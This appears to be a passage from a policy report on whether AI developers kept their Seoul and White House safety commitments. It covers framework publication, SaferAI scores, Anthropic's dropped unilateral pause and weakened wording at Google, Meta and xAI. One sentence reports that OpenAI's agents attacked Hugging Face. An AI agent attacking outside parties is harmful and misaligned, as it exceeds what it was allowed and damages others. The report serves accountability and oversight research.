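On METR's list, ten of the original sixteen companies had published something. On 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. Both counts can be true because a company could publish something without fulfilling every component.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked what each company had published against each part of the Seoul commitments. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, reports that the group found six companies had met the commitments in full, four had met them in part and six had fallen short. The last six seem very likely to be the six without a framework on METR's list. If so, the four that partly met the commitments had published incomplete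 frameworks.

The Midas Project named Meta and xAI among the companies that fell short, though both had published a document. The other two are probably Cohere and Naver. METR compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine of them, all except Cohere's, Naver's and NVIDIA's. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company has to add safeguards, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon.

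| Test | Original sixteen | All twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Company appears on METR's early-2025 list, drafts included | 10 | 11 |
| The same, leaving out xAI's draft | 9 | 10 |
| The same, and METR later found capability thresholds in the framework | 7 | 8 |
| Company had publicly met every component, according to The Midas Project | 6 | not assessed |

The third row is an estimate. It assumes that the frameworks METR examined in December 2025 already had thresholds in their early-2025 versions, although some companies had revised theirs in between. It is also a little stricter than the Seoul text, which lets a company define thresholds by estimated risk or the strength of its safeguards instead of by what a model can do. Cohere or Naver could therefore argue that its framework has thresholds of another kind.

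Nine of the sixteen signatories had published a finished framework around the deadline, and six or seven had published one that included the main components they had promised. The Midas Project's count of six is a better measure of whether companies did what they said, but it depends on one group's reading of what each component requires. The group gave none of these six companies a grade above B-. METR's count of ten is easier to reproduce because anyone can open the documents, but METR warns that including a framework does not mean endorsing its substance.

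The figure of twelve in later work refers to twelve of the twenty signatories, namely the ten on METR's first list plus Magic and NVIDIA. NVIDIA, which was not an original signatory, was the only company to join those with a framework between early 2025 and December 2025. Over the same period, xAI finished its draft and OpenAI replaced its beta framework with a second version.

### xAI's two deadlines

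xAI missed the Seoul deadline in substance and then missed a second deadline that it had set itself. xAI (2025) published eight pages headed "draft" in February 2025. The file name gives the date as 20 February, ten days after the summit opened. That doesn't rule out an earlier posting, and the draft would have fallen short of the promise even if xAI had published it on time.

xAI expected its draft framework to apply to "future models not currently in development", which left out every Grok model the company was then offering or building. This scope was narrower than that of the Seoul commitments, which cover the frontier models a company develops and deploys, including those already in use.

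The draft also lacks thresholds. It lists six tests of dangerous knowledge or skill and five measures related to losing control of a model, but each has a placeholder letter and an example instead of a limit, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" for a test of practical virology. xAI wrote that it would choose the tests and set the limits for malicious use in a future version, and that its plans for loss of control were "not yet fully developed". In paragraph II of the Seoul commitments, signatories agreed to set thresholds that someone can check for a breach, which is impossible when the limit is a placeholder.

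The examples were also odd. The draft itself reports that the best models already scored 35.4% on the virology test, more than double the suggested limit. That limit makes sense only if xAI meant to test Grok with its safeguards on, so that it would refuse most of the questions. The draft implies this by treating safeguards as adequate only when Grok's results are within the limits, but it doesn't state it explicitly.

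xAI promised an updated version "within three months". That meant 20 May 2025 at the latest, counting from the date in the file name. The finished framework, which xAI (2025) dated 20 August, therefore came three months after the company's own deadline and a little over six months after the Seoul one. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on The Midas Project's tracking, puts the delay at six months and calls the deadline self-imposed. Six months is right for the date in the Seoul commitments, but the deadline that xAI alone had set was the one in May.

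The August version qualifies as a framework, though a thin one. It applied to xAI's models generally and set two numerical limits. xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure. The MASK limit matches the example in the draft, while the biology and chemistry limit is new and uses questions that xAI had developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. xAI did not fill in the draft's other ten blanks in this version. It set no numerical limit for cyberattacks, for instance, saying that outside testers had found its models less able than a human professional. xAI again said that it planned to add more thresholds.

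Later versions are weaker evidence of whether xAI kept its Seoul promise, because a company that must publish a framework by law would presumably do so whether or not it had made that promise. xAI (2025) revised the framework on 30 December 2025 and stated that it complied with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. xAI (2026) issued another version, effective 30 June 2026. The August 2025 version is the last that xAI published voluntarily, or nearly so.

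Without thresholds, xAI's February draft counts only as nominal compliance.

### The eight companies without a framework

Samsung complied nominally. Its document is called a safety framework, but it covers AI that runs on a device, and METR keeps it separate from the frameworks for severe risks. IBM published a description of governance practices that it already had. The promise was to publish a framework "focused on severe risks", and a summary of existing practice is a different kind of document, so non-compliance seems the fairer verdict for IBM. Someone who gives more credit for openness might call it nominal compliance.

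The remaining six are 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. They include all three Chinese signatories. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to join in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported that the organisers had approached others and that their absence did not necessarily mean they lacked interest. 01.AI and MiniMax joined in February 2025, but neither has published a framework.

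Nationality doesn't explain much, though. Mistral is French and Inflection is American, and even signatories with the same home government to consult acted differently. In South Korea, Naver published a framework and Samsung published something narrower. In the United Arab Emirates, G42 published a framework, but the Technology Innovation Institute did not.

The late joiners had three days between joining and the deadline. That is too little time to write a serious safety framework, so NVIDIA should not be judged harshly for missing the deadline. But companies joining that late would have known whether they could meet it. Magic evidently had a framework ready, and NVIDIA published one within ten months. 01.AI and MiniMax still had none in December 2025, when the short notice no longer excused the delay.

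In June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute listed Mistral and Zhipu as signatories whose framework was "not published". Zhipu had answered the institute's questionnaire, so the finding about it doesn't depend only on an outsider failing to find a document on a Chinese website. Mistral had also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Gallagher notes places similar obligations on signatories. Mistral may therefore have written a framework for regulators without publishing it, although it had promised in Seoul to publish one.

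METR's December 2025 count is the latest for the other four, and for IBM and Samsung. The Future of Life Institute doesn't rate any of these six, so one of them could have published a framework in 2026 without it appearing in either record.

### Signatories without frontier models

The one serious defence for a signatory with no framework is that it doesn't build frontier models. The Seoul text partly supports this. It defines frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and a closing note in AGORA's copy adds that references to AI models or systems "pertain to frontier AI models or systems only". The promise to publish is in a sentence that commits companies to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly and to demonstrate how they have done so. On this reading, a company with no frontier model has nothing to demonstrate.

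The argument is strongest for a company like Samsung, whose framework covers models small enough to run on a device. It is weaker for Mistral and for Zhipu, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as a frontier AI company and ranks third among suppliers of language models to Chinese businesses. But neither description means that Zhipu's models match the best in the world, and either company could reasonably argue that it falls outside the definition.

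Read that strictly, the definition excuses almost everyone, because only a few developers have a model as good as the best at any given moment. Cohere, Naver and G42 could probably have used the same defence in February 2025, but they published frameworks anyway. If the promise bound only the leading companies, the two governments should not have announced sixteen signatories, and the smaller companies should not have accepted the credit. Jimmy Pham, the Midas Project's programme manager, made much the same complaint, saying that companies should not profit from the reputation that safety promises bring without keeping them.

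The wording about publication also counts against the defence, because it applies to all "the above organisations", sets one date, and makes no exception for a company that has yet to build a frontier model. The UK government said in its press release that the companies "will each publish safety frameworks".

A company also doesn't need a frontier model to write a framework. Much of the document is a plan for what the company will do if a future model becomes too dangerous, and it makes sense to write that plan before the model exists. Magic did this, committing in a passage quoted by METR to develop detailed tests for dangerous abilities before it deployed frontier coding models. xAI's draft applied only to future models, which was a fault because xAI already had Grok, but would have been reasonable for a company with no frontier model. METR has written an example framework for "pre-frontier"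 AI, which it offers as an illustration, not a recommendation.

The defence therefore works for some of the Seoul commitments but not for the promise to publish. A company can't breach a duty to assess a frontier model that it doesn't have, or to hold back a release that it never planned. With little effort, it could still have published a short document explaining why it had no frontier model, how it would know when it was close to one, and what it would do then. On that reading, Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax did not keep the promise to publish. If the definition instead applies to every sentence of the text, some of these companies had no obligations, and their signatures meant very little.

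### What governments did about it

No government appears to have publicly named a company for missing the date. The British government came closest when it answered a parliamentary question in July 2025 about what it was doing to help ensure that all the signatories honoured their commitments (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Feryal Clark, then a junior minister in the science department, replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements". She added that the AI Security Institute, the department's testing body, was in continuing discussions with all major developers about how they were putting their frameworks into practice.

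The published part of the minister's answer mentions neither the February deadline nor the companies that had missed it. At the time, at least seven signatories had no framework for severe risks in any form, and xAI had missed both of its deadlines. The private discussions may have had some effect, since xAI published its full framework six weeks after the minister's answer, but nothing on record connects the two. Eleven months later, Mistral and Zhipu still had no public framework.

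The UK Parliament took up voluntary commitments again in 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A parliamentary committee wrote to ask whether the government still considered such commitments sufficient or was thinking about new legal requirements.

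## What the safety frameworks say, and how they were later changed

Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had a safety framework by the end of 2025. The signatories had also promised that their frameworks would cover the points set out in paragraphs I to VIII of the Seoul text, and most of the twelve companies wrote something on most of them. They were weakest on thresholds that an outsider could check (paragraph II) and on stopping work when safeguards fall short (paragraph IV). Since the Paris summit, Anthropic, Google and xAI have loosened parts of their frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise that it would stop work regardless of what its competitors did.

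### SaferAI's scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve documents for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. It used 65 weighted criteria in four groups, with each group worth a quarter of a company's total. The groups cover how a company identifies dangers, how much risk it will accept and how it would measure that, what safeguards it plans, and who makes and checks the decisions.

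A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it never mentions the subject, 10% for a bare mention, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and 100% only if it leaves almost no room for improvement. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The researchers published a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 scores, so readers can check them against the text.

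One criterion, for example, requires a company to state the most risk it would accept in each area, such as a number of deaths for biological weapons or a sum of money for cyberattacks. Meta scored 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it has to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google scored 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

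| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
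| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best of all twelve combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

A low score does not in itself mean that a company broke its promise. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to learn from accidents, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. Many of the criteria are not in the Seoul text. For instance, eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Paragraph VI requires companies to assign roles and responsibilities, but it doesn't mention a risk officer or internal audit.

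The bottom row of the table shows what a company would score if, on each criterion, it copied whichever of the twelve frameworks did best. That score is 54%, three times the median. This gap is harder for the companies to excuse, because at least one company has already put in writing each element needed to reach that score. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could adopt board committees and auditors like those in banking or nuclear power. It is narrowest in risk analysis, probably because nobody yet has good methods to copy.

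The 54% may be somewhat higher than is practical. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that the researchers regard as leading in capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta). A company with weaker models may find it easier to make a strict promise, because it is less likely to have to act on it soon.

The ranking also depends on the method. SaferAI read only the frameworks and scored Meta one point above Google. AI Lab Watch, which also considered other evidence about the companies, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI's paper discloses that it had helped G42 write its framework, which ranked third. The scores measure whether a commitment is present, so a company could score well for a threshold set so high that nothing would trigger it.

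### The Midas Project's grades

The Midas Project's letter grades from February 2025 measure compliance with the Seoul promise more closely, because they are based on its check of each component. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-. Six companies received an F, probably the six with no framework for severe risks. The Midas Project found the thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. But it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing the dangers that safety researchers worry about, such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers.

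When the tracker went online, its maker advised readers not to take the grades too seriously and described them as one opinionated view of how good the commitments were as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. A grade therefore reflects both whether a company did what it promised and how good the result was, so a company could satisfy every component and still get no more than a B-.

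The two assessments can differ. Meta came fourth on SaferAI's scale, where strengths in one area make up for gaps in another, but The Midas Project named it among the companies that had missed at least one component. The component test is better for deciding whether a company kept its word, though it still helps to look at the paragraphs individually.

### Anthropic and Cohere, paragraph by paragraph

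Anthropic's framework scored highest of the twelve and Cohere's lowest. SaferAI scored Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force from May 2025 to February 2026. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, calls its document the Secure AI Frontier Model Framework.

**Paragraph I, assessing risks.** Anthropic committed to a full assessment whenever the effective computing power behind its models had grown fourfold or six months of later improvements had accumulated. No other company tied its testing to both time and computing power. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from "low" to "very high", and Stelling and colleagues thought it had the clearest process for deciding which risks came first. But they gave it zero for its plans to test what its models can do. Cohere's risk assessment also leaves out some of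 the severe risks the commitments were meant to address, including nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating models, because Cohere considered the research on them immature.

**Paragraph II, thresholds.** Anthropic described capabilities that would require stricter safeguards, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and described levels 2 and 3 in detail, but left level 4 largely undefined. Cohere complied with this paragraph only nominally. METR found no capability thresholds in its framework. The framework does have risk ratings, which Cohere could argue serve as thresholds, but its rules for approving a release are too vague to show which rating would block one.

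Seoul thresholds have to be checkable, and Anthropic has also had trouble with this. In February 2026 the company conceded that its preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. If the company that wrote the threshold can't tell whether a model has crossed it, outsiders are unlikely to be able to tell either.

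Companies also agreed to define their thresholds with input from trusted actors and to explain how they chose them. Google scored 10% for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept, because it mentioned relevant research and industry forums. Every other company scored zero. Some companies may have consulted their governments privately, so the verdict on consultation is undetermined. But the explanation was supposed to accompany the thresholds, and no company described a process for setting its risk tolerance.

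**Paragraph III, safeguards.** For ASL-2, Anthropic listed security measures in six categories, including offices, staff and suppliers. For ASL-3, it mostly described the result it wanted. Cohere listed measures such as refusing harmful requests and monitoring outputs, but did not specify which apply at which level of capability. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI did not specify this either. Amazon did best on security alone, with nearly three pages that even name its encryption standards. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

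**Paragraph IV, stopping.** METR counts conditions for halting deployment among the common elements of a framework, but companies differ greatly in how firmly they commit to them. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored highest for a policy of halting development, but each got only 50%. Cohere was among the eight companies that got 25% or less.

Anthropic called its policy a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This wording is very close to Seoul's, but the policy allowed an exception. If another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

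It is hard to say what would count as breaking **Paragraph V**, which covers continual improvement. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a May 2024 forum post that quickly checked companies against the commitments, skipped this paragraph as too "meta" to evaluate. Cohere did unusually well on a related point. It and Meta described their processes for spotting new kinds of risk after release better than the other companies did, although both gave little detail.

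**Paragraph VI, responsibility.** Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer who approved training and deployment decisions and made sure the policy had enough resources. Staff could report breaches anonymously, and an outside firm would check roughly once a year whether the company had followed its own procedures. At Cohere, the chief executive delegated authority over risk to the chief scientist, and the framework did not provide for structured reports to senior management. Assigning this role arguably met the wording of the commitment, but little else in the framework shows how Cohere would hold the chief scientist accountable.

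Cohere did better on paragraphs VII and VIII, which cover openness and the involvement of outsiders. It described the kinds of information it meant to publish and planned to bring in independent security testers and outside red-teamers. Anthropic promised summaries of its test results to the public and fuller information to its board and government bodies. Both companies meet paragraph VIII, which only requires them to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part. Google, by contrast, did not commit in its framework to publishing evaluation results. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, but the Seoul text does not require that.

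Judging by these documents, Anthropic in 2025 had most of what the Seoul text required, but with real gaps in paragraph II. Cohere complied with paragraphs II and IV in name only.

### Anthropic gives up the unilateral pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, in which Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. The 2024 and 2025 versions kept the substance of that commitment.

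Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are more demanding. For example, a developer whose models could largely automate AI research should be able to make a strong case that even a top-tier state could not use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations as a whole that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

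An appendix still contains a promise to delay, but it covers only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Anthropic's working test for such a model is whether it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
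- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It will then delay as needed until its own measures are at least as good.

Neither applies if a careless competitor is close behind. A promise to stop would disadvantage Anthropic most in that situation, which is why outsiders would most want one then.

In that case Anthropic can go ahead, but it must explain why in a report. If part of its justification is that others are creating the risk anyway, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

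The new version requires much more disclosure. Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals against which it will publicly grade itself. Outside review of a risk report is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. None of Anthropic's models met the condition in February 2026, although the company was running trial reviews.

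Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite in a post published the same day: the thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements planned for more capable models. On the last point, it cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

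In the framework itself, Anthropic argued more broadly that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

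*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reported that many people who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI company's safety promises worthless. Anthropic's argument about pausing alone may well be right, but it applied in 2023 too, when the company made the promise anyway. The difference is that the company is now more likely to have to keep that promise.

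Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In its update log, Anthropic described one change in version 3.1, from April 2026, as a clearer statement of something already true of version 3.0. In February it had also given staff more ways to report suspected breaches, which is relevant to paragraph VI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, still keeps the recommendations for the industry separate and includes the appendix on competitors.

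### Halting at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

**OpenAI** has kept a rule for halting development. Its beta framework, from December 2023, allowed further development only if the risk remaining after safeguards was below "critical", the top level. In the 2025 version, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" at critical capability thresholds. One such threshold, for AI that improves itself, is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI did not promise to withdraw a model it had already released.

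Under the 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on the safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), the report must cover every identified route to severe harm, how well the safeguards worked in tests and how much risk remains. The group only advises, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, "including accepting residual risks". They can also act without the group, though a board committee can review their decisions and the board can reverse them. OpenAI can also judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do. The 2025 version dropped a useful part of the beta, a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk.

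**Google** moved from version 2.0 of its framework to version 3.0 in 2025. Version 2.0 already made the whole policy somewhat conditional. Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", because some safeguards benefit society much less unless every leading developer applies them. Version 3.0 went further and allowed Google to justify a release by how little it would add to the risk that competitors already pose.

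Stelling and colleagues list several other changes. Google had promised that it "will" update its safety arguments after further testing, but later wrote that it "may". Its threshold for AI research no longer includes the example of doubling the pace of AI progress, and it replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Not all of the changes weakened the framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes a new, exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation and two separate thresholds for AI research.

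**Meta** made the plainest promise of the four, committing in its 2025 framework to stop development if its safeguards fail. But a model crosses Meta's threshold only if it "would uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so it doesn't cross the threshold if another company's model can already do the same thing. Meta also promised to protect a model that crosses the threshold from theft only as far as this was technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

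**xAI** wrote in August 2025 that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". This wording leaves the decision entirely to xAI. In its February draft, xAI had generally written "would" where the August version has "may". It had also promised to tell law enforcement "immediately" about an emergency and to have outside red teams test its safeguards. In August, it wrote that it "may notify" the authorities, and it removed the promise of outside testing.

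All four companies issued new versions of their frameworks in June 2026, after SaferAI's comparison ended, so some of this wording may have changed again. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved Meta up to fourth place and xAI down to seventh, based on much more than safety frameworks.

These documents all use relative standards. If Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all measure themselves partly against each other, one company that lowers its standards makes it easier for the rest to do the same. But the Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if less careful ones continue. Both points seem right, which suggests that the companies cannot solve the problem through their individual frameworks.

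### Did the Seoul text allow these changes?

In AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, the opening lets companies change their approaches if they publish their reasons, which supports Anthropic's case. But in paragraph IV, companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below their thresholds, which counts against Anthropic.

On the permissive reading, the promise to stop is one of the approaches, because the opening passage covers all eight paragraphs. The approaches are meant to help companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks", and Anthropic believes that pausing on its own could increase the overall risk. Anthropic also published the new policy with a log of changes and a long explanation, as the passage calls for.

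On the strict reading, companies may change how they assess risks or which safeguards they use, but they may not drop a commitment not to build something, because that isn't really a method. Such a commitment would mean little if a company could cancel it with a blog post.

The strict reading is more convincing, partly because the opening passage begins by allowing companies to change their approaches "given the evolving state of the science". Anthropic's point about ambiguous thresholds is a scientific reason, but its reasons for no longer stopping alone are competitors and the political climate, which are not scientific. Still, the text does refer to all eight paragraphs, and a company can cite that reference in good faith.

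Even on the strict reading, Anthropic's new policy breaches only one of the two promises in Paragraph IV, the one about what its framework must contain. The framework has to set out a process under which the company continues only if the remaining risk is below the threshold. Version 3.0 has no such rule for when a careless competitor is close behind, so Anthropic's compliance on this point went from largely substantive to nominal in February 2026. A company breaks the other promise, which is about conduct, by developing or deploying a model above its threshold without adequate safeguards, and rewriting a policy is not evidence of that.

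Meta's framework shows a weakness in the Seoul text. Companies may define their thresholds by capabilities, safeguards or "other relevant risk factors", which presumably include what competitors' models can already do. Meta can therefore comply with paragraph IV without ever having to stop developing or deploying a model, as long as a competitor's model already has the same capabilities. Anthropic's retreat looks worse than Meta's position partly because Anthropic's original promise was clearer.

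Google and xAI are harder to defend than Anthropic on whether they explained their changes. Stelling and colleagues found that both had weakened commitments without clear justification. xAI can reply that its February document was only a draft, and either company may have kept or improved its internal practice while simplifying what it published. But even the permissive reading requires companies to explain their changes, so these changes were nominal compliance at best.

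### When publishing became a legal duty

Three sets of rules now make frameworks more than a voluntary matter for large developers.

- California's SB 53 is the transparency act that xAI cited in its December 2025 framework. The framework it requires has to cover models that a developer uses only internally. A company can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.
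- The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which commits them to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. Stelling and colleagues describe this as a duty to supply the document to the office, which is weaker than the Seoul promise to publish it.
- New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to create and publish frameworks, according to Anthropic's post. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq, a legal news service.

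These rules make any new framework from a large developer, even its first, weaker evidence that the Seoul promise had an effect. METR (2025) counted nine policies in March 2025 beyond the three it had examined the previous August. Companies published those nine as the Seoul deadline approached and before the Californian law existed, so they are decent evidence that the promise had some effect. The versions that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI issued in June 2026 are much weaker evidence, because by then the law gave large developers a separate reason to publish.

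The content can still be informative where it goes beyond the law. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two months later, it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally from the Responsible Scaling Policy. It is unlikely to have done so if it thought the law required such a promise, so what companies write about halting still seems to be mostly their own choice.

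California's fines may even encourage weaker wording, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to write "may" instead of "will". SaferAI's researchers accept that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability, but they regard that exposure as part of the point of having a framework.

The frameworks also influenced the laws. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules. Anthropic makes the same claim and counts this among its policy's successes. If they are right, the frameworks helped create a duty that now also binds large developers that never signed the Seoul commitments.

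## What companies say when asked

Companies do not publish everything they do about safety, so journalists, the Brennan Center for Justice and the Future of Life Institute have put questions to signatories since 2024. In their answers, companies described some practices they had not mentioned elsewhere and made a few admissions. But replying was voluntary, and hardly anyone checked the answers. In the institute's latest survey, the four companies that did not answer also had the four lowest scores.

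### A year after the first pledges

In July 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original White House signatories what they had done in the year since signing. All but Inflection answered. The magazine found some progress on red-teaming, cybersecurity, insider threats, watermarking and research on societal risks, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. The magazine thought the companies had more to do on public reports about their systems and on ways for outsiders to report flaws.

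This is nearly the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found in published documents, where companies did much better on public reports than on security for model weights. Both findings can be right, because a company can tell a reporter that it has invested in cybersecurity without describing any specific controls, and such a statement would have received no credit in the audit.

Merve Hickok of the University of Michigan, one of the magazine's outside experts, thought the companies were "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy AI and wanted the US to regulate them, Hindi (2024) reported for the university in *Hickok*. Her standard is stricter than the White House's, since a company could keep all eight promises without having developed safe and trustworthy AI.

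Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, also from the first anniversary, relied on Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed developers for AI Lab Watch. He pointed out that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. Google, Microsoft and Meta's bounties excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He still thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, because the promise on rewards was vague enough to allow such gaps. A bounty that covers a chatbot's software but not what users can get the model to do seems close to compliance in name only.

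Stein-Perlman also noticed that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger on the White House list. A Meta spokesperson told Transformer that the company did not test for self-replication specifically but did assess autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor. This answer rules out the possibility that Meta ran self-replication tests without reporting them, at least for mid-2024. If the commitment covered Meta's models, which is unclear from the scope clause, Meta had not done something it promised to do.

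After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they still meant to keep the commitments. Inflection, Scale AI and NVIDIA indicated that they did. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Amazon, IBM, OpenAI and Salesforce sent statements that did not directly answer the question, and the article quotes no reply from the other seven. The three companies that reaffirmed the commitments scored lower in Wang and colleagues' audit of the published record, at 50% or less each, than Anthropic and Microsoft, which both scored over 70%.

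### The Brennan Center's letters

In December 2024, the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, asked companies for written statements on what they had done to keep their AI promises. It asked mainly about the AI Elections Accord, a set of eight promises that 27 technology companies made in February 2024 about deceptive AI content in elections. It also asked White House signatories about their 2023 commitments, invited them to answer point by point, and told them it would publish an analysis of both.

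The published study, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), rates only the elections accord, so it is not evidence that companies kept or broke the White House commitments.

Its method still shows what can go wrong with self-reports. According to the study's appendix, the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the researchers assumed good faith and did not check any claim against outside information. Their top rating was therefore "commitment met per self-report". Google earned it on public education for a detailed letter to Senator Mark Warner, in which it reported a €25 million investment. It got only a partial rating on the same commitment for a vaguer statement on the accord's website, because it had written less there.

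Low ratings had a similar problem, since about two-thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent no report. Whether companies responded also depended on who asked. Warner got some information from 85% of the companies, but only twelve answered the Brennan Center.

### Six companies on their White House promises

The Brennan Center published the replies. Six address the White House commitments: those from Amazon, Google, Inflection, OpenAI, Palantir and Stability. Microsoft wrote only about elections. The published emails include nothing from Anthropic or Meta, although the researchers had written to all signatories of the elections accord, including those two companies.

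**Inflection** revealed the most, perhaps because it had published so little before. It wrote that it encrypts its model weights and that only authorised staff with additional background checks can handle them. Wang and colleagues had given Inflection no credit for this. The reply doesn't prove the company had these controls all along, but it is a good reason to treat the earlier score as a gap in disclosure.

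Inflection also acknowledged that it was still "exploring ways to involve independent expert teams" in testing its models, eighteen months after promising to use such experts. It said it planned to publish regular reports on its systems, which suggests that it was not yet doing so. It also acknowledged having no formal watermarking system, although this was not a breach if, as Wang and colleagues believed, its flagship model produced no images or audio.

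**Amazon** was less direct. Schrantz (2025), replying for the company, described in-house tests of its Nova models and work with other companies on methods for testing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. On security, she wrote about encryption of customers' data and a certification for Amazon's cloud business, but did not mention model weights, the subject of commitment 3.

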